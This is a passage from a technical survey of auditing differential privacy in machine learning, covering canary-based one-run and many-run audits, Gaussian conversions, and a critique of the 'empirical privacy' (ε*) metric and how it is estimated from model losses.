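The number of runs also limits how large a bound an audit can establish. Jagielski and colleagues calculated that even a test that never errs gives a bound of only 4.54 at 99% confidence with 500 runs on each dataset. To reach a bound of 8 at 95% confidence, even a perfect test would need about 11,000 runs on each dataset.

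Real tests are far from perfect, partly because DP-SGD limits each record's effect on the model. Jagielski and colleagues first tried a standard attack that adds a small pattern to some training images and changes their labels. On pictures of clothing, it gave a bound of at most 0.11, even when they added no noise at all and no finite ε was true. They did better with canaries placed in the direction in which the training data vary least, where a small push on the model is easiest to notice. For some common settings, this brought the bound to within about a factor of ten of the proved ε. (They inserted several copies of the canary at once, so they had to divide the measured ε by the number of copies.)

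The test can use anything an attacker can compute from the model, not just the loss on the canary, because post-processing preserves the guarantee. In *Adversarial Sample-Based Approach for Tighter Privacy Auditing in Final Model-Only Scenarios*, Yoon, Jeung and No (2024) trained classifiers of handwritten digits with a proved ε of 10 and used a blank image as the canary. They adjusted the pixels of a second image until its loss differed as much as possible between models trained with and without the canary. The loss on this second image gave a bound of 4.914, while the loss on the canary gave 4.385.

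Both figures rely on a conversion through Gaussian differential privacy. Yoon and colleagues put the upper limits for the two rates into

μ ≥ Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR) − Φ⁻¹(FNR),

and then convert μ to ε. In the example above, the limits of 3.7% and 64.3% give μ ≥ 1.42. If the algorithm's trade-off curve really is Gaussian, this means ε ≥ 6.6 at δ = 10⁻⁵, almost three times the 2.3 that the same counts gave before. The difference comes entirely from the assumed shape of the curve, which fills in false positive rates far too low to measure. A randomised response with ε = 2.3 could have the same two error rates. So the counts refute any claim of μ below 1.42, but they refute a claim of ε = 5 only for an algorithm known to have a roughly Gaussian curve.

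The Gaussian assumption also greatly reduces the amount of training needed. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) report in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* that, without it, high confidence often takes thousands or millions of observations. When they could see every update during training, they needed only two training runs, because each update supplied a new observation.

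### Training once

*Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) replaces the many training runs with a single run that uses many canaries. The auditor picks m canaries and flips a fair coin for each one, adding it to the training data on heads and leaving it out on tails. All the other training records go in as usual. After the run, the auditor scores each canary without looking at the coins, for example by how far training lowered the loss on that canary. The auditor guesses "in" for the highest scores and "out" for the lowest, can abstain on the rest, and then counts how many guesses match the coins.

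Differential privacy limits how many can match. Take δ = 0 first. Before training, each canary has a 50% chance of being in the data. The model that comes out is at most e^ε times as likely with the canary as without it, so by Bayes' rule the odds that the canary was in are at most e^ε to 1. The same limit applies to the odds that it was out. Either way, a guess is right with probability at most

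e^ε/(1 + e^ε),

which is 73% for ε = 1 and 98.2% for ε = 4.

All the guesses depend on the same model, so they aren't independent. Earlier researchers had tested many canaries at once and assumed that this dependence did no harm, which Steinke and colleagues later proved. The limit applies to each coin even when the previous coins are known, so one can apply it to the canaries one at a time. The chance of getting at least v of r guesses right is therefore never higher than for a binomial distribution with r trials and success probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε). A mechanism that applies randomised response separately to each coin reaches this maximum.

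Suppose an auditor guesses on 1,000 canaries and gets 750 right. Taken at face value, a success rate of 75% means ε = ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.10. To allow for luck, Steinke and colleagues give a simple bound on the binomial distribution. The chance that the number of correct guesses reaches

r · e^ε/(1 + e^ε) + √(½ · r · ln(1/β))

is at most β. With r = 1,000 and β = 0.05, the second term is 38.7. Setting the whole expression equal to 750 gives a success probability of 0.711, and ln(0.711/0.289) is about 0.90. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that ε is at least 0.90. Using the exact binomial probabilities instead raises this to about 0.98.

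With m canaries, a positive δ adds at most 2mδ to the probability of a false alarm, or two percentage points for 1,000 canaries and δ = 10⁻⁵.

### Why one model is enough

The auditor can draw a conclusion about the algorithm from a single model because the auditor chose at random which canaries to include in the training data. If the algorithm had an ε below 0.90, 750 correct guesses would occur at most 5% of the time over repeated coin flips and training runs. This holds regardless of where the canaries came from or how hard they are to learn.

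If an algorithm ignores its data and always returns the same weights, those weights contain no information about the coins, so each guess is right with probability 50%, however the auditor scores the canaries. The chance of 750 correct guesses is then below 10⁻⁵⁰, so an auditor who sees that many can rule this algorithm out, which nobody could do from the weights alone.

Without the coin flips, the argument fails. Members might have lower losses than non-members simply because they are older or easier to predict, and audits without randomised inclusion must deal with such differences in some other way. The auditor also has to be involved before training starts. (Even one randomly chosen canary allows a cruder test, which ranks its loss among those of the alternatives that stayed out.)

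### Choosing the best result afterwards

Steinke and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They audited in the *white-box* setting, where the auditor sees every intermediate model. They could also insert artificial updates as canaries, each acting on a different weight. With 5,000 canaries and δ = 10⁻⁵, they reported bounds of 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5 for models with proved ε values of 1, 2, 4 and 8. At ε = 8, the canaries reduced accuracy only slightly, from 78% to 76%.

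These bounds are somewhat too high because Steinke and colleagues tried several numbers of guesses and reported the best result. They acknowledged that this reduces the confidence level. A 5% risk of error applies only if the auditor fixes the number of guesses in advance. An auditor who tries ten numbers and keeps the best result has ten chances to get a high bound by luck. The same problem arises in many-run audits when the auditor picks the threshold that gives the largest bound, as Yoon and colleagues did.

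In *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026) corrected the results of earlier audits for selection bias, which reduced the bounds by 5% to 93%. Without the correction, some audits contradicted a correct guarantee up to four times as often as their confidence level allowed. For a nominal error rate of 5%, that would be up to 20% of the time.

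The auditor can correct for this with standard statistical methods, either by choosing the threshold on one set of results and calculating the bound on another, or by dividing the allowed error among all the options tried. If the auditor in the example had tried ten different numbers of guesses and picked the best, dividing the error would lower β from 0.05 to 0.005 and the bound from 0.90 to 0.84.

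### What one run can miss

A one-run audit may never reach the true ε, even with perfect statistics and unlimited canaries. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2026), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, identify three reasons and illustrate each with an algorithm that has no finite ε.

The first algorithm picks one record at random and publishes it. The auditor can be sure about that one canary, but a single correct guess is weak evidence, since a coin flip would be right half the time. To gather enough evidence, the auditor must also guess about canaries the algorithm revealed nothing about, and the success rate falls towards 50%. Abstaining helps when an algorithm exposes many records, but not when it exposes only one.

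The second algorithm publishes the whole dataset with a small probability p and otherwise publishes nothing. A single run will probably publish nothing, so the auditor's expected success rate is only ½ + p/2. An audit that uses many runs will also probably miss the leak unless the auditor trains often enough to see the dataset published.

The third algorithm treats each record as a 0 or a 1 and publishes only whether their sum is odd or even. Someone who knows every record except Alice's can work out hers exactly, and differential privacy is supposed to protect against such a person. But the auditor in a one-run audit doesn't know how the other coins fell. With more than two records, the auditor learns nothing about any one canary from the published answer, and the success rate is 50%. Keinan and colleagues call this problem *interference*. A many-run audit avoids it by holding all the other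 records fixed.

One run is provably enough to approach the true ε only if the number of canaries with nearly the worst possible exposure grows without limit. Algorithms that process each record separately meet this condition, but training adds up the effects of many records in each update. Artificial canaries that push on separate weights get around this, but they limit the auditor to one canary per weight.

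Relaxing that limit can help. Keinan and colleagues simulated DP-SGD with 1,000 weights and a proved ε of 2. The average bound was 0.49 with one canary per weight and 0.62 with eight. Beyond a certain number, interference outweighed the benefit of extra canaries. They also proposed revealing each coin to the auditor after the corresponding guess, so that the auditor can subtract that canary's effect before the next guess. The audit remains valid because the limit on each guess's accuracy holds even when the earlier coins are known, which is also why one-run auditing works. In a simplified, single-update version of DP-SGD, the ordinary audit got worse with more than five canaries per weight, while the new one kept improving.

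### Using more than the number of correct guesses

Another source of slack is the (ε, δ) pair itself. Steinke and colleagues showed this for the Gaussian mechanism with μ = 1, which has ε = 4.38 at δ = 10⁻⁵. They calculated the result of an audit with 100,000 canaries, each protected by its own noise so that the canaries don't interfere with one another. The best strategy was to guess on only the 1,510 canaries with the most extreme scores and abstain on the rest. About 1,439 of those guesses would be right, but the resulting lower bound on ε would be only 2.675.

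The bound is so low because it has to hold for every algorithm that satisfies the same (ε, δ) pair. One such algorithm reveals extra information about many canaries at once in 5% of runs. At 95% confidence, the auditor can't rule out that the audited run was one of those runs. This possibility in effect multiplies δ by hundreds or thousands. Noisy training is unlikely to behave like this, but a calculation that uses only ε and δ can't exclude it.

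An audit based on f-DP tests a whole trade-off curve instead of one (ε, δ) pair, so it can exclude privacy claims that a test of one pair can't. Saeed Mahloujifar and colleagues developed a one-run f-DP audit. They put the canaries into groups, trained on one randomly chosen canary from each group, and then guessed which canary had been chosen. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (2025) also uses f-DP and reports tight results for several mechanisms.

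In *Let's Ask Gauss*, Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026) use canaries' scores directly instead of converting them into guesses. In white-box auditing, a canary's score is the sum of how far each noisy update moved in that canary's direction. With thousands of updates, the score's distribution is close to normal. In one of their settings, the scores of absent canaries should centre on 0 and those of present canaries on about 4.1, with a standard deviation of about 2.6 in both groups. Agrawal and colleagues estimate the two means and two standard deviations from a single run and build a 95% confidence region around them. They report the smallest ε implied by any pair of normal distributions in that region.

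On CIFAR-10 with a proved ε of 8, this gave a bound of about 6.7. In the same experiment, the f-DP audit gave 4.7 and the original one-run audit gave 3.3. With only 100 canaries, the new method gave higher bounds than the other two did with nearly 2,500.

A tighter bound makes it possible to catch smaller mistakes. Agrawal and colleagues planted three errors in training code that was supposed to guarantee ε = 8, and ran all three audits on each version:

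| Training code | True ε | Counting correct guesses | f-DP audit | Gaussian scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.0 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Twice as many updates as planned | 12.1 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Records sampled twice as often as planned | 18.9 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 16.2 |
| Half the necessary noise | 22.0 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 15.8 |

An audit detects an error when its bound is above 8. Counting correct guesses detected none of the three errors, the f-DP audit detected two, and the Gaussian method detected all three.

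The gain again depends on assuming that the scores follow a normal curve. A sample of 5,000 canaries is too small to measure events that happen once in 100,000 times, so the part of the distribution that matters for δ = 10⁻⁵ must be extrapolated from the curve. Agrawal and colleagues checked that the scores fit the curve, except in the extreme tails, where they had few observations. The planted errors all changed the position or width of the two distributions but kept them roughly normal. The test could miss a bug that occasionally leaked a record in some other way. The confidence region also comes from repeatedly resampling the scores, so its 95% coverage is only approximate.

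### When the auditor sees only the finished model

White-box auditing suits a developer who wants to check code. An outsider is more likely to have *black-box* access, meaning they can add ordinary records to the training data and query the final model. One-run bounds are much weaker in this setting. In *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference*, Liu, Boglioni and colleagues (2025) audited private CIFAR-10 classifiers using only the final model. With 47,500 training images and 5,000 canaries, the original one-run method gave an average bound of 0.16.

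Membership is hard to guess partly because some images have a low loss whether or not the model trained on them. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a second model, on images that the first had never seen, to predict the range of scores each image would get as a non-member. They then scored each canary by how unusual its result was within its predicted range. This raised the bound from 0.16 to 0.21, and roughly tripled it in some smaller datasets, but the highest average bound in any setting was about 0.5. They tried many numbers of guesses and reported the best result without correcting for that choice, so the true figures are probably lower. Unlike in the white-box setting, the f-DP audit had no consistent advantage over counting correct guesses.

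It also helps to use canaries that each have a large effect on their own score and little effect on the scores of the others. *Detectability without Interference* (Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues, 2026) starts with training images that have these two properties, then adjusts their pixels to strengthen the first while keeping the canaries' internal representations as unrelated as possible. On CIFAR-10, an attacker with a 5% FPR could identify 31% of these canaries, compared with 22% of images with wrong labels and 5% of ordinary images (no better than chance).

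An earlier method for designing canaries, by Matteo Boglioni and colleagues, reached 15% and took 96 to 120 hours of computation, while the new one took 1.2 hours. But when Dagréou and colleagues used both sets of canaries to audit differentially private training, the results were about the same. They conclude that one-run audits still detect less than many-run audits when only the final model is available.

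In *UniAud*, Liu and Xiong (2025) report closing that gap, but for a different task. They train the model on artificial canaries made of random pairs, so that learning one pair doesn't help with any other, and they judge each canary without ranking it against the rest. With one run and black-box access, their bounds matched those from audits with thousands of runs. Because this training data exists only for the audit, the result shows whether the private training code works, not how much a model trained on a hospital's records would reveal about its patients. To measure that, they propose a second version that trains one model on the real task and the audit task together, which slightly reduces accuracy.

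## Restating the test for one fixed model

All the audits described so far need someone who can retrain the model, or at least choose canaries before training starts. Negoescu and colleagues at LinkedIn wanted a measure for auditors who can do neither. They point out that a company's auditors may be a separate team from its developers. Their proposal, published in July 2023 and revised in February 2024, adapts the inequality behind differential privacy to a single trained model. They call the resulting condition *empirical privacy*.

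### The definition

Take a finished model and its training set of n records. The model gives each record a definite loss, so nothing is left to chance until someone picks a record to ask about. Negoescu and colleagues compare two ways of picking it: at random from the training set, or at random from the population that the training set came from. Write P_train and P_pop for the two sets of probabilities. The model is (ε, δ)-empirically private if, for every threshold τ,

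P_train(loss ≤ τ) ≤ e^ε · P_pop(loss ≤ τ) + δ

and

P_pop(loss ≤ τ) ≤ e^ε · P_train(loss ≤ τ) + δ.

P_train(loss ≤ τ) is the fraction of training records with a loss of τ or less. Suppose ε = 1, δ = 0, and 10% of the population has a loss of at most 0.05. Then between 3.7% and 27% of the training records may have a loss that low.

*Lost in the Averages* (2024) evaluates membership attacks by varying the random starting weights, which requires training more models. Empirical privacy varies only the record:

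| | Differential privacy | Empirical privacy |
|---|---|---|
| What is fixed | The two datasets | The model and its training set |
| What is random | The noise in training | The choice of record |
| What the test compares | Models trained with and without one person's record | One model's losses on training records and on the population |
| Pairs covered | Every pair of neighbouring datasets | One pair: this training set and its population |
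| Regions covered | Every set of outputs | "Loss at most τ", for every τ |

*Lowering the cost of anonymization* describes differential privacy informally as protection for every individual, even in the worst case, against an attacker with perfect background knowledge. Empirical privacy is much weaker because it averages over the training records, applies only to the one trained model, and assumes an attacker who judges a record by its loss alone.

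*Gaussian Membership Inference Privacy* (2023) uses the same curve as μ-GDP but assumes the attacker has only the abilities needed for membership inference, not complete knowledge. Its μ is still a property of a training algorithm, but it limits a weaker attacker. The ε in empirical privacy likewise appears in a familiar inequality but limits something different.

### Why the definition cannot cover every region

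Differential privacy covers every possible set of outputs. If empirical privacy did the same, practically every model would fail.

If the model's outputs are continuous, as predicted probabilities usually are, we can choose the region to be the set of exact outputs that the model gives on its n training records. Every training record's output falls in this region, so the region's probability under P_train is 1. A fresh record almost never produces exactly one of those n values, so the region's probability under P_pop is 0. The condition becomes 1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ, which fails for every ε unless δ is 1.

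This would happen even to a model that ignored its training data, because the test compares a finite list with a continuous distribution. *Approximation Theorems Related to the Coupon Collector's Problem* (2010) states that the total variation distance between a discrete distribution and a continuous one is always 1. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Here it is the largest possible gap between TPR and FPR, so a value of 1 means a perfect test exists.

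But nobody could use this test without already having the training records. Under differential privacy, the attacker can know both datasets because the training noise still hides which one the mechanism used. Once the model is fixed, the membership list is the only secret, so anyone who has the list to run the test already knows what it is meant to reveal.

Negoescu and colleagues therefore allow only the basic loss test, which declares "member" when the loss is at or below a threshold. Only the order of the losses matters. They measure loss by the log-odds of the right answer, which ranks records in the same order as its log-probability would and so produces the same regions.

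### Four inequalities and one number

For a given threshold, let t be the FPR and η the FNR:

t = P_pop(loss ≤ τ) and η = P_train(loss > τ).

An auditor can choose t first and then find the threshold. For t = 1%, the threshold is the loss that 1% of the population falls at or below. Ye and colleagues set the threshold this way in one of their attacks. They argue that this is more realistic than the usual practice of trying all thresholds and reporting the results, because a real attacker has to commit to a threshold beforehand.

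The definition compares two probabilities in both directions. Doing this for the records at or below the threshold, and again for those above it, gives four inequalities:

| Records compared | Inequality | Solved for e^ε |
|---|---|---|
| Loss ≤ τ, training share on the left | 1 − η ≤ e^ε · t + δ | e^ε ≥ (1 − δ − η)/t |
| Loss > τ, population share on the left | 1 − t ≤ e^ε · η + δ | e^ε ≥ (1 − δ − t)/η |
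| Loss > τ, training share on the left | η ≤ e^ε · (1 − t) + δ | e^ε ≥ (η − δ)/(1 − t) |
| Loss ≤ τ, population share on the left | t ≤ e^ε · (1 − η) + δ | e^ε ≥ (t − δ)/(1 − η) |

Any ε that satisfies all four must be at least as large as the logarithm of the largest ratio. The auditor repeats the calculation at several thresholds and keeps the highest result, which Negoescu and colleagues call *Epsilon\**:

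ε\* = ln max{(1 − δ − η)/t, (1 − δ − t)/η, (η − δ)/(1 − t), (t − δ)/(1 − η), 1},

where the maximum also runs over the thresholds. The 1 keeps ε\* from going below zero when δ pushes all the ratios below 1.

The invented counts from the background section can serve as an example. At a threshold of 0.1, the FPR was 20% and the FNR 40%. With δ = 0.001, the four ratios are about 3.0, 2.0, 0.5 and 0.3. At the stricter threshold of 0.01, the FPR was 2% and the FNR 85%, and the largest ratio is (1 − 0.001 − 0.85)/0.02, or 7.45. So ε\* = ln 7.45, or about 2.0. It comes from the finding that training records were about seven times as likely as other records to have a loss of 0.01 or less. (These are raw counts of 100 records each, so chance could have moved the result considerably.)

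Auditors use the ratios (1 − δ − η)/t and (1 − δ − t)/η to test an algorithm. Those two are enough for differential privacy because it also covers the test with the two answers swapped, which supplies the other two inequalities. A family of loss thresholds doesn't include the swapped test, so an auditor has to check all four inequalities. The extra two matter only at thresholds where training records are *less* likely than other records to have a low loss.

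### A gap between the definition and the formula

Negoescu and colleagues present ε\* as a lower bound on the ε in their definition. As the definition stands, this isn't true.

Their proof derives two of the four inequalities by replacing the region with its complement. That step is sound for differential privacy because the complement of a set of outputs is also a set of outputs. But the complement of "loss at most τ" is "loss above τ", and their definition does not cover regions of that kind.

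A simple case shows how much this can matter. Suppose the population's losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the training losses between 0 and 0.5. Treat both distributions as continuous, as if the training set were very large, and set δ = 0.

| Threshold τ | FPR t | FNR η | (1 − η)/t | (1 − t)/η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 25% | 50% | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.40 | 40% | 20% | 2 | 3 |
| 0.49 | 49% | 2% | 2 | 25.5 |
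| 0.50 | 50% | 0% | 2 | infinite |

The definition as written considers only regions of the form "loss at most τ". Training records are at least as likely as population records to fall in any such region, and at most twice as likely, so the model is empirically private with ε = ln 2, or about 0.69. But ε\* is infinite, because half of the population has a loss above 0.5 and no training record does. Therefore ε\* can't be a lower bound on the empirical ε. A small positive δ doesn't change this, because ε\* stays infinite until δ reaches 0.5.

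The repaired definition requires both inequalities for every region "loss at most τ" and every region "loss above τ". All four conditions then follow directly, and ε\* is a valid lower bound. If the auditor knows the two loss distributions exactly and checks every threshold, ε\* is the smallest ε that satisfies the repaired definition.

The added regions limit how sure an attacker can be that a record was *not* used. In the example, anyone who sees a loss of 0.7 knows that the record wasn't in the training set. That can be sensitive. If a bank trains a model only on borrowers who repaid their loans, a borrower whose record is missing may well have defaulted. Differential privacy protects against both the conclusion that a record was used and the conclusion that it wasn't, so the repaired definition is also closer to differential privacy.

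With real models, these regions can easily dominate the result. For Carlini and colleagues' image classifier, the 1% of photographs with the highest losses were all non-members. If the test set contained equal numbers of members and non-members, a threshold just below those losses has an FPR of 98% and an FNR of zero. At that threshold, the original definition compares 100% of members with 98% of non-members, which requires an ε of only 0.02. But the ratio (1 − δ − t)/η is infinite for any δ below 2%.

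The gap makes no difference when the trade-off curve between the two loss distributions is symmetric, as it is for two normal distributions with equal variances. Overfitting often makes the curve less symmetric, with training losses bunched near zero and a long tail of high losses in the population. An auditor should therefore report which ratio produced ε\*. A high value may mean that the model exposes members, or only that it makes some non-members easy to rule out.

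### Trouble at the ends of the loss scale

Restricting the regions to thresholds doesn't completely remove the problem with finite training sets. A model that ignores its data can't reveal anything about its 1,000 training records, but it can still fail the test. Its losses on those records are 1,000 random draws from the population's losses. If the threshold is just below the lowest of them, t, the fraction of the population with losses below the threshold, is about 0.1% on average. No training record falls below the threshold, so η = 1, and the inequality t ≤ e^ε · (1 − η) + δ reduces to t ≤ δ. If δ is 10⁻⁵, there is about a 99% chance that t exceeds δ, in which case no finite ε satisfies the inequality. The repaired definition has the same problem at the upper end, just above the highest training loss.

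Negoescu and colleagues discuss the ends of the scale and observe that a threshold below all losses has t = 0 and η = 1, which gives ε\* = 0. But they overlook slightly higher thresholds, where η is still 1 and t is already greater than δ.

Their advice to keep δ far below 1/n makes this more likely. They reason that the expected number of records identified outright is then below one, but that relies on the noise in training. For a fixed model, δ is a share of records. If δ is below 1/n, the condition P_train ≤ e^ε · P_pop + δ fails for every finite ε when even one training record has a lower loss than anything in the population. A δ of 5/n would nearly always let the model that ignores its data pass with some finite ε, but it would also allow five records to be completely exposed.

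Auditors avoid infinite values by checking only a limited list of thresholds or by fitting smooth curves to the losses. Both methods are sensible, but the resulting value describes a smoothed version of the training set, which is not quite what the definition refers to.

### Attacks that a loss threshold misses

A low ε\* limits attackers who compare every record's loss with the same threshold. Other attackers may do far better.

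Ye and colleagues partly justify loss thresholds by showing that, under certain assumptions, the likelihood-ratio test for a random record and a random model approximately compares the loss with a constant. They stress that this doesn't prove the test optimal, since the assumptions may fail in practice and the approximation needs a large dataset. They expect a constant threshold to be too crude for a particular model or record.

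Two of the attacks by Ye and colleagues use a different threshold for each record. The first trains many reference models without the record and declares "member" only if the target model's loss on the record is unusually low compared with theirs. The second uses the target model to relabel fresh data and trains imitation models on that data, to estimate what loss the record would have if the target model had never seen it. Ye and colleagues identified especially vulnerable records by comparing which ones the different attacks detected. On these records, their strongest attack ranked a random member above a random non-member up to 98.4% of the time.

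A simplified example shows how wide the gap can be. Suppose records vary in difficulty and, on some suitable scale, the model's loss on a non-member equals its difficulty. Difficulty follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5, and training on a record lowers its loss by exactly 1. An attacker with a single threshold has to tell apart two normal curves whose means differ by a fifth of a standard deviation, which corresponds to μ = 0.2. The conversion formula then gives ε ≈ 0.73 at δ = 10⁻⁵. An attacker who knows each record's difficulty, perhaps from reference models, can tell members from non-members without error by checking whether the loss is 1 lower than expected.

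Bai (2025), in *RMR*, raises the same objection to risk measures that depend on one attack, and argues that an ideal measure would not depend on any particular attack and would address whatever makes all of them possible. Empirical privacy doesn't meet that standard, but it can be adapted to other attacks. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) describes existing membership attacks as threshold tests that differ mainly in the statistic they compare with the threshold. An auditor can replace the loss with a better statistic, such as the difference between the loss and the average loss on reference models, and calculate the same four ratios. Negoescu and colleagues likewise say that ε\* can be derived from other attacks. The result is a different ε\*, so anyone reporting it should name the statistic used.

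### Guarantees that no longer hold

Differential privacy holds whatever else the attacker knows, as Kairouz and colleagues emphasise. Empirical privacy does not, because it averages over records that an attacker may be able to tell apart. Suppose 1% of the training records, and 1% of the population, belong to patients with a rare disease. The model has memorised the records of those in its training set, so their losses are all below 0.1, while the losses of rare-disease patients outside it are all above 0.1. Among everyone else, 10% have a loss below 0.1, whether or not they are in the training set. At that threshold, the TPR is 10.9% and the FPR is 9.9%, so the largest ratio gives an ε of only about 0.10. But somebody who knows that Alice has the disease can tell with certainty from her loss whether the model trained on her record.

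Composition fails as well. In the example where training lowers a record's loss by 1, the company might also release a second model, trained on entirely separate data. On the second model, the first model's training records look like the rest of the population, so by itself it reveals nothing about who was in the first training set, and its ε for those records is 0. But its loss on each record equals the record's difficulty, so subtracting the first model's loss from the second's gives 1 for every member and 0 for every non-member. A release with ε ≈ 0.73 and a release with ε = 0 together reveal every record's membership, whereas under differential privacy, adding an output that doesn't depend on a training set can't weaken the guarantee for that set.

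The composition theorem of Kairouz and colleagues requires every mechanism to draw its own independent noise. Two finished models draw no new noise, and an attacker can query both with the same record. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (2024) gives the example of two exact salary statistics that each seem harmless but together can reveal one employee's pay. The theorem fails here because the randomness is fixed, not because the dataset is. *Individual Differential Privacy* (2016) studies a relaxation that protects only the actual dataset and its neighbours, but it keeps the mechanism's randomness, and the usual composition theorems still hold.

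A definition much weaker than differential privacy may not compose as well. In *Differential privacy from axioms*, Blanc, Pires and Pitassi (2025) consider any measure of an algorithm's privacy for which the loss from many releases grows more slowly than their number. They also require that reordering or relabelling the records not weaken privacy, that a private algorithm not reveal almost the whole dataset, and that using k times as much data allow the loss to shrink to about 1/k. They prove that any algorithm that is private by such a measure has a differentially private counterpart that solves the same statistical tasks, though it may need polynomially more data. Some earlier relaxations, which protect typical datasets instead of all of them, compose only linearly. The theorem concerns algorithms, so it doesn't settle what is possible for a single model. Negoescu and colleagues state no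 composition rule for ε\*, and the example with two models rules out a general one.

The post-processing guarantee holds only in a narrow form. Rounding the losses, or applying any other function that keeps them in order, can't raise ε\*, because every threshold on the new values corresponds to a threshold on the old ones. A function that reverses the order, such as converting the loss into the model's confidence in the right answer, turns low-loss regions into high-loss regions, which the repaired definition covers and the original doesn't. The guarantee extends no further. A model's reported probabilities could contain the whole membership list in their last digits, where a loss threshold would barely detect it, just as an algorithm can hide Alice's record in the last digits of the weights. ε\* also doesn't limit an attacker who has the weights, because it depends only on the losses.

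## Computing the number from a model's losses

To compute ε\*, an auditor needs the model's losses on its training records and on comparable records that weren't used in training. Negoescu and colleagues call this black-box access because the auditor never looks at the weights. But the auditor also needs the list of training records, which an ordinary user of the model doesn't have.

### The procedure

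1. Before training, the developer sets aside a random part of the data and trains on the rest. The auditor later receives both parts, with the correct labels. The random split makes the held-out records a fair sample of the population. With non-members from another source, the losses may differ for reasons that have nothing to do with training, a problem studied by Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run*.
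2. The auditor runs the finished model on every record in both parts and calculates the losses. This requires the probability the model gives to the right answer, so an interface that returns only the top label isn't enough.
3. The auditor chooses δ, normally far below 1/n, where n is the number of training records.
4. The auditor draws up a list of thresholds and, for each one, estimates the FPR t from the held-out losses and calculates the FNR η from the training losses. (The same threshold applies to everybody, whereas an attack on one named person could use a threshold set for that person's record.)
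5. The auditor calculates the four ratios at each threshold, takes the largest of them all, and takes its logarithm.

The training algorithm doesn't need to be random. The procedure works for boosted decision trees, for example, which many developers train deterministically.

An auditor who has all the training losses knows the error rate η exactly at any given threshold, because the definition of empirical privacy averages over the actual training set. The other error rate, t, refers to a whole population, and the auditor sees only a sample of it.

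### Raw counts at the ends of the scale

A finite held-out sample makes the problem at the ends of the loss scale worse. Taken literally, this procedure returns infinity for practically any model. The lowest loss across both sets belongs to either a training record or a held-out record. If it belongs to one of the n training records, a threshold at that loss has t = 0 and 1 − η = 1/n, so (1 − δ − η)/t is a positive number divided by zero. If it belongs to one of the N held-out records, the same threshold has t = 1/N and 1 − η = 0, so (t − δ)/(1 − η) is infinite. One of these ratios is therefore infinite unless records tie for the lowest loss or δ is larger than 1/n or 1/N.

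As in audits of algorithms, an infinite value can be based on very little evidence. In an example from *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022), two more trials could be enough to eliminate that evidence.

In *Picture the Epsilon*, Zareian Jahromi, Haque and colleagues (2026) measured how often infinite values arise by chance. They study whether face-image generators hide a person's identity, and tested their methods on artificial data with a known ε. In one test they compared pairs of identical distributions, so the true ε was 0. Converting the raw error rates to ε gave infinity in 897 of 1,440 comparisons (62%), though they used only two of the four ratios.

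In their simulations, Negoescu and colleagues kept the estimate finite by discarding every raw error rate below 0.1% or above 99.9%. The estimate is still too high when the true value is 0. If the model reveals nothing and a threshold has 10 expected records below it in each of two equally large sets, the actual counts might easily be 13 and 8, which gives ln(13/8), or about 0.49. At another threshold, the counts might be 9 and 11. The ratios scatter around 1, but the auditor keeps only the largest, and the formula doesn't allow a negative ε\* that could offset a high one. The scatter is also greatest at the ends of the scale, where the counts are smallest and the largest ratios usually occur.

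### Fitting normal curves instead

Negoescu and colleagues therefore recommend fitting a smooth curve to each set of losses and reading t and η off the curves. They first transform the losses in four steps:

- rescale them so that the lowest loss in either set becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1;
- add 1;
- turn each result x into p = e^(−x);
- take the logit, log(p/(1 − p)).

They then fit one normal distribution to the transformed training losses and another to the transformed held-out losses. The transformation reverses the order of the losses, but this only swaps the four ratios with one another and leaves their maximum unchanged.

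They compared the two methods on simulated losses whose true distributions they knew. They drew the losses from Gamma distributions, which can't go below zero, with a shape parameter of 2 for the training losses and 2, 3, 4 or 5 for the population. They used samples of 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 losses and repeated each simulation ten times. When the two distributions were identical, both methods gave values above the true ε\* of 0, but the fitted curves came closer. Both methods improved with larger samples in this case. When the distributions differed, raw counts fell further below the true value than the fitted curves did.

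That second result is less impressive than it sounds, because the two methods had different cut-offs. Raw error rates had to lie between 0.1% and 99.9%, but fitted ones only between δ and 1 − δ. For shapes 2 and 3 with δ = 10⁻⁵, the exact ε\* is about 5.6, reached at an FPR of about one in 13 million. Discarding rates below 0.1% limits the estimate to about 2.8, even with unlimited data.

Negoescu and colleagues also checked how well normal curves fit real losses. They fitted a curve to some of the losses from an Adult model (a classifier that predicts people's income), drew artificial losses from the curve, and compared these with the remaining real losses using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. This test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. They tried mixtures of up to 20 normal curves and samples of 100 to 1,000 losses, on one model trained privately and one trained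 without privacy. Most tests found no significant difference. A single normal curve was good enough for most sample sizes, especially for the private model, so they kept it for simplicity.

But these tests give almost no information about the part of the curve that determines ε\*. With 1,000 losses on each side, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the 5% level detects only gaps of about six percentage points or more, but ε\* can depend on error rates of a thousandth of a percent.

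The tails are also doubtful. After the first two steps every loss lies between 1 and 2, so the final values all lie between about −1.85 and −0.54, but a normal curve continues past both limits. The lowest observed loss becomes −0.54, so if the largest ratio comes from above that value, it describes a region with no records from either set.

Small errors in the fit also affect ε\*. If two fitted curves have the same centre but one is 10% wider than the other, ε\* at δ = 10⁻⁵ is about 1.5. With 1,000 losses in each set, chance alone typically makes the fitted widths differ by about 3%, which gives an ε\* of about 0.4 even when the true value is 0.

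The audit by Agrawal and colleagues also extrapolates from normal curves, but with better justification, because each canary's score is a sum over thousands of noisy updates. A model's losses on different people's records aren't sums of this kind. Some people are much harder to predict than others, and the losses need not follow a normal curve.

### A worked example

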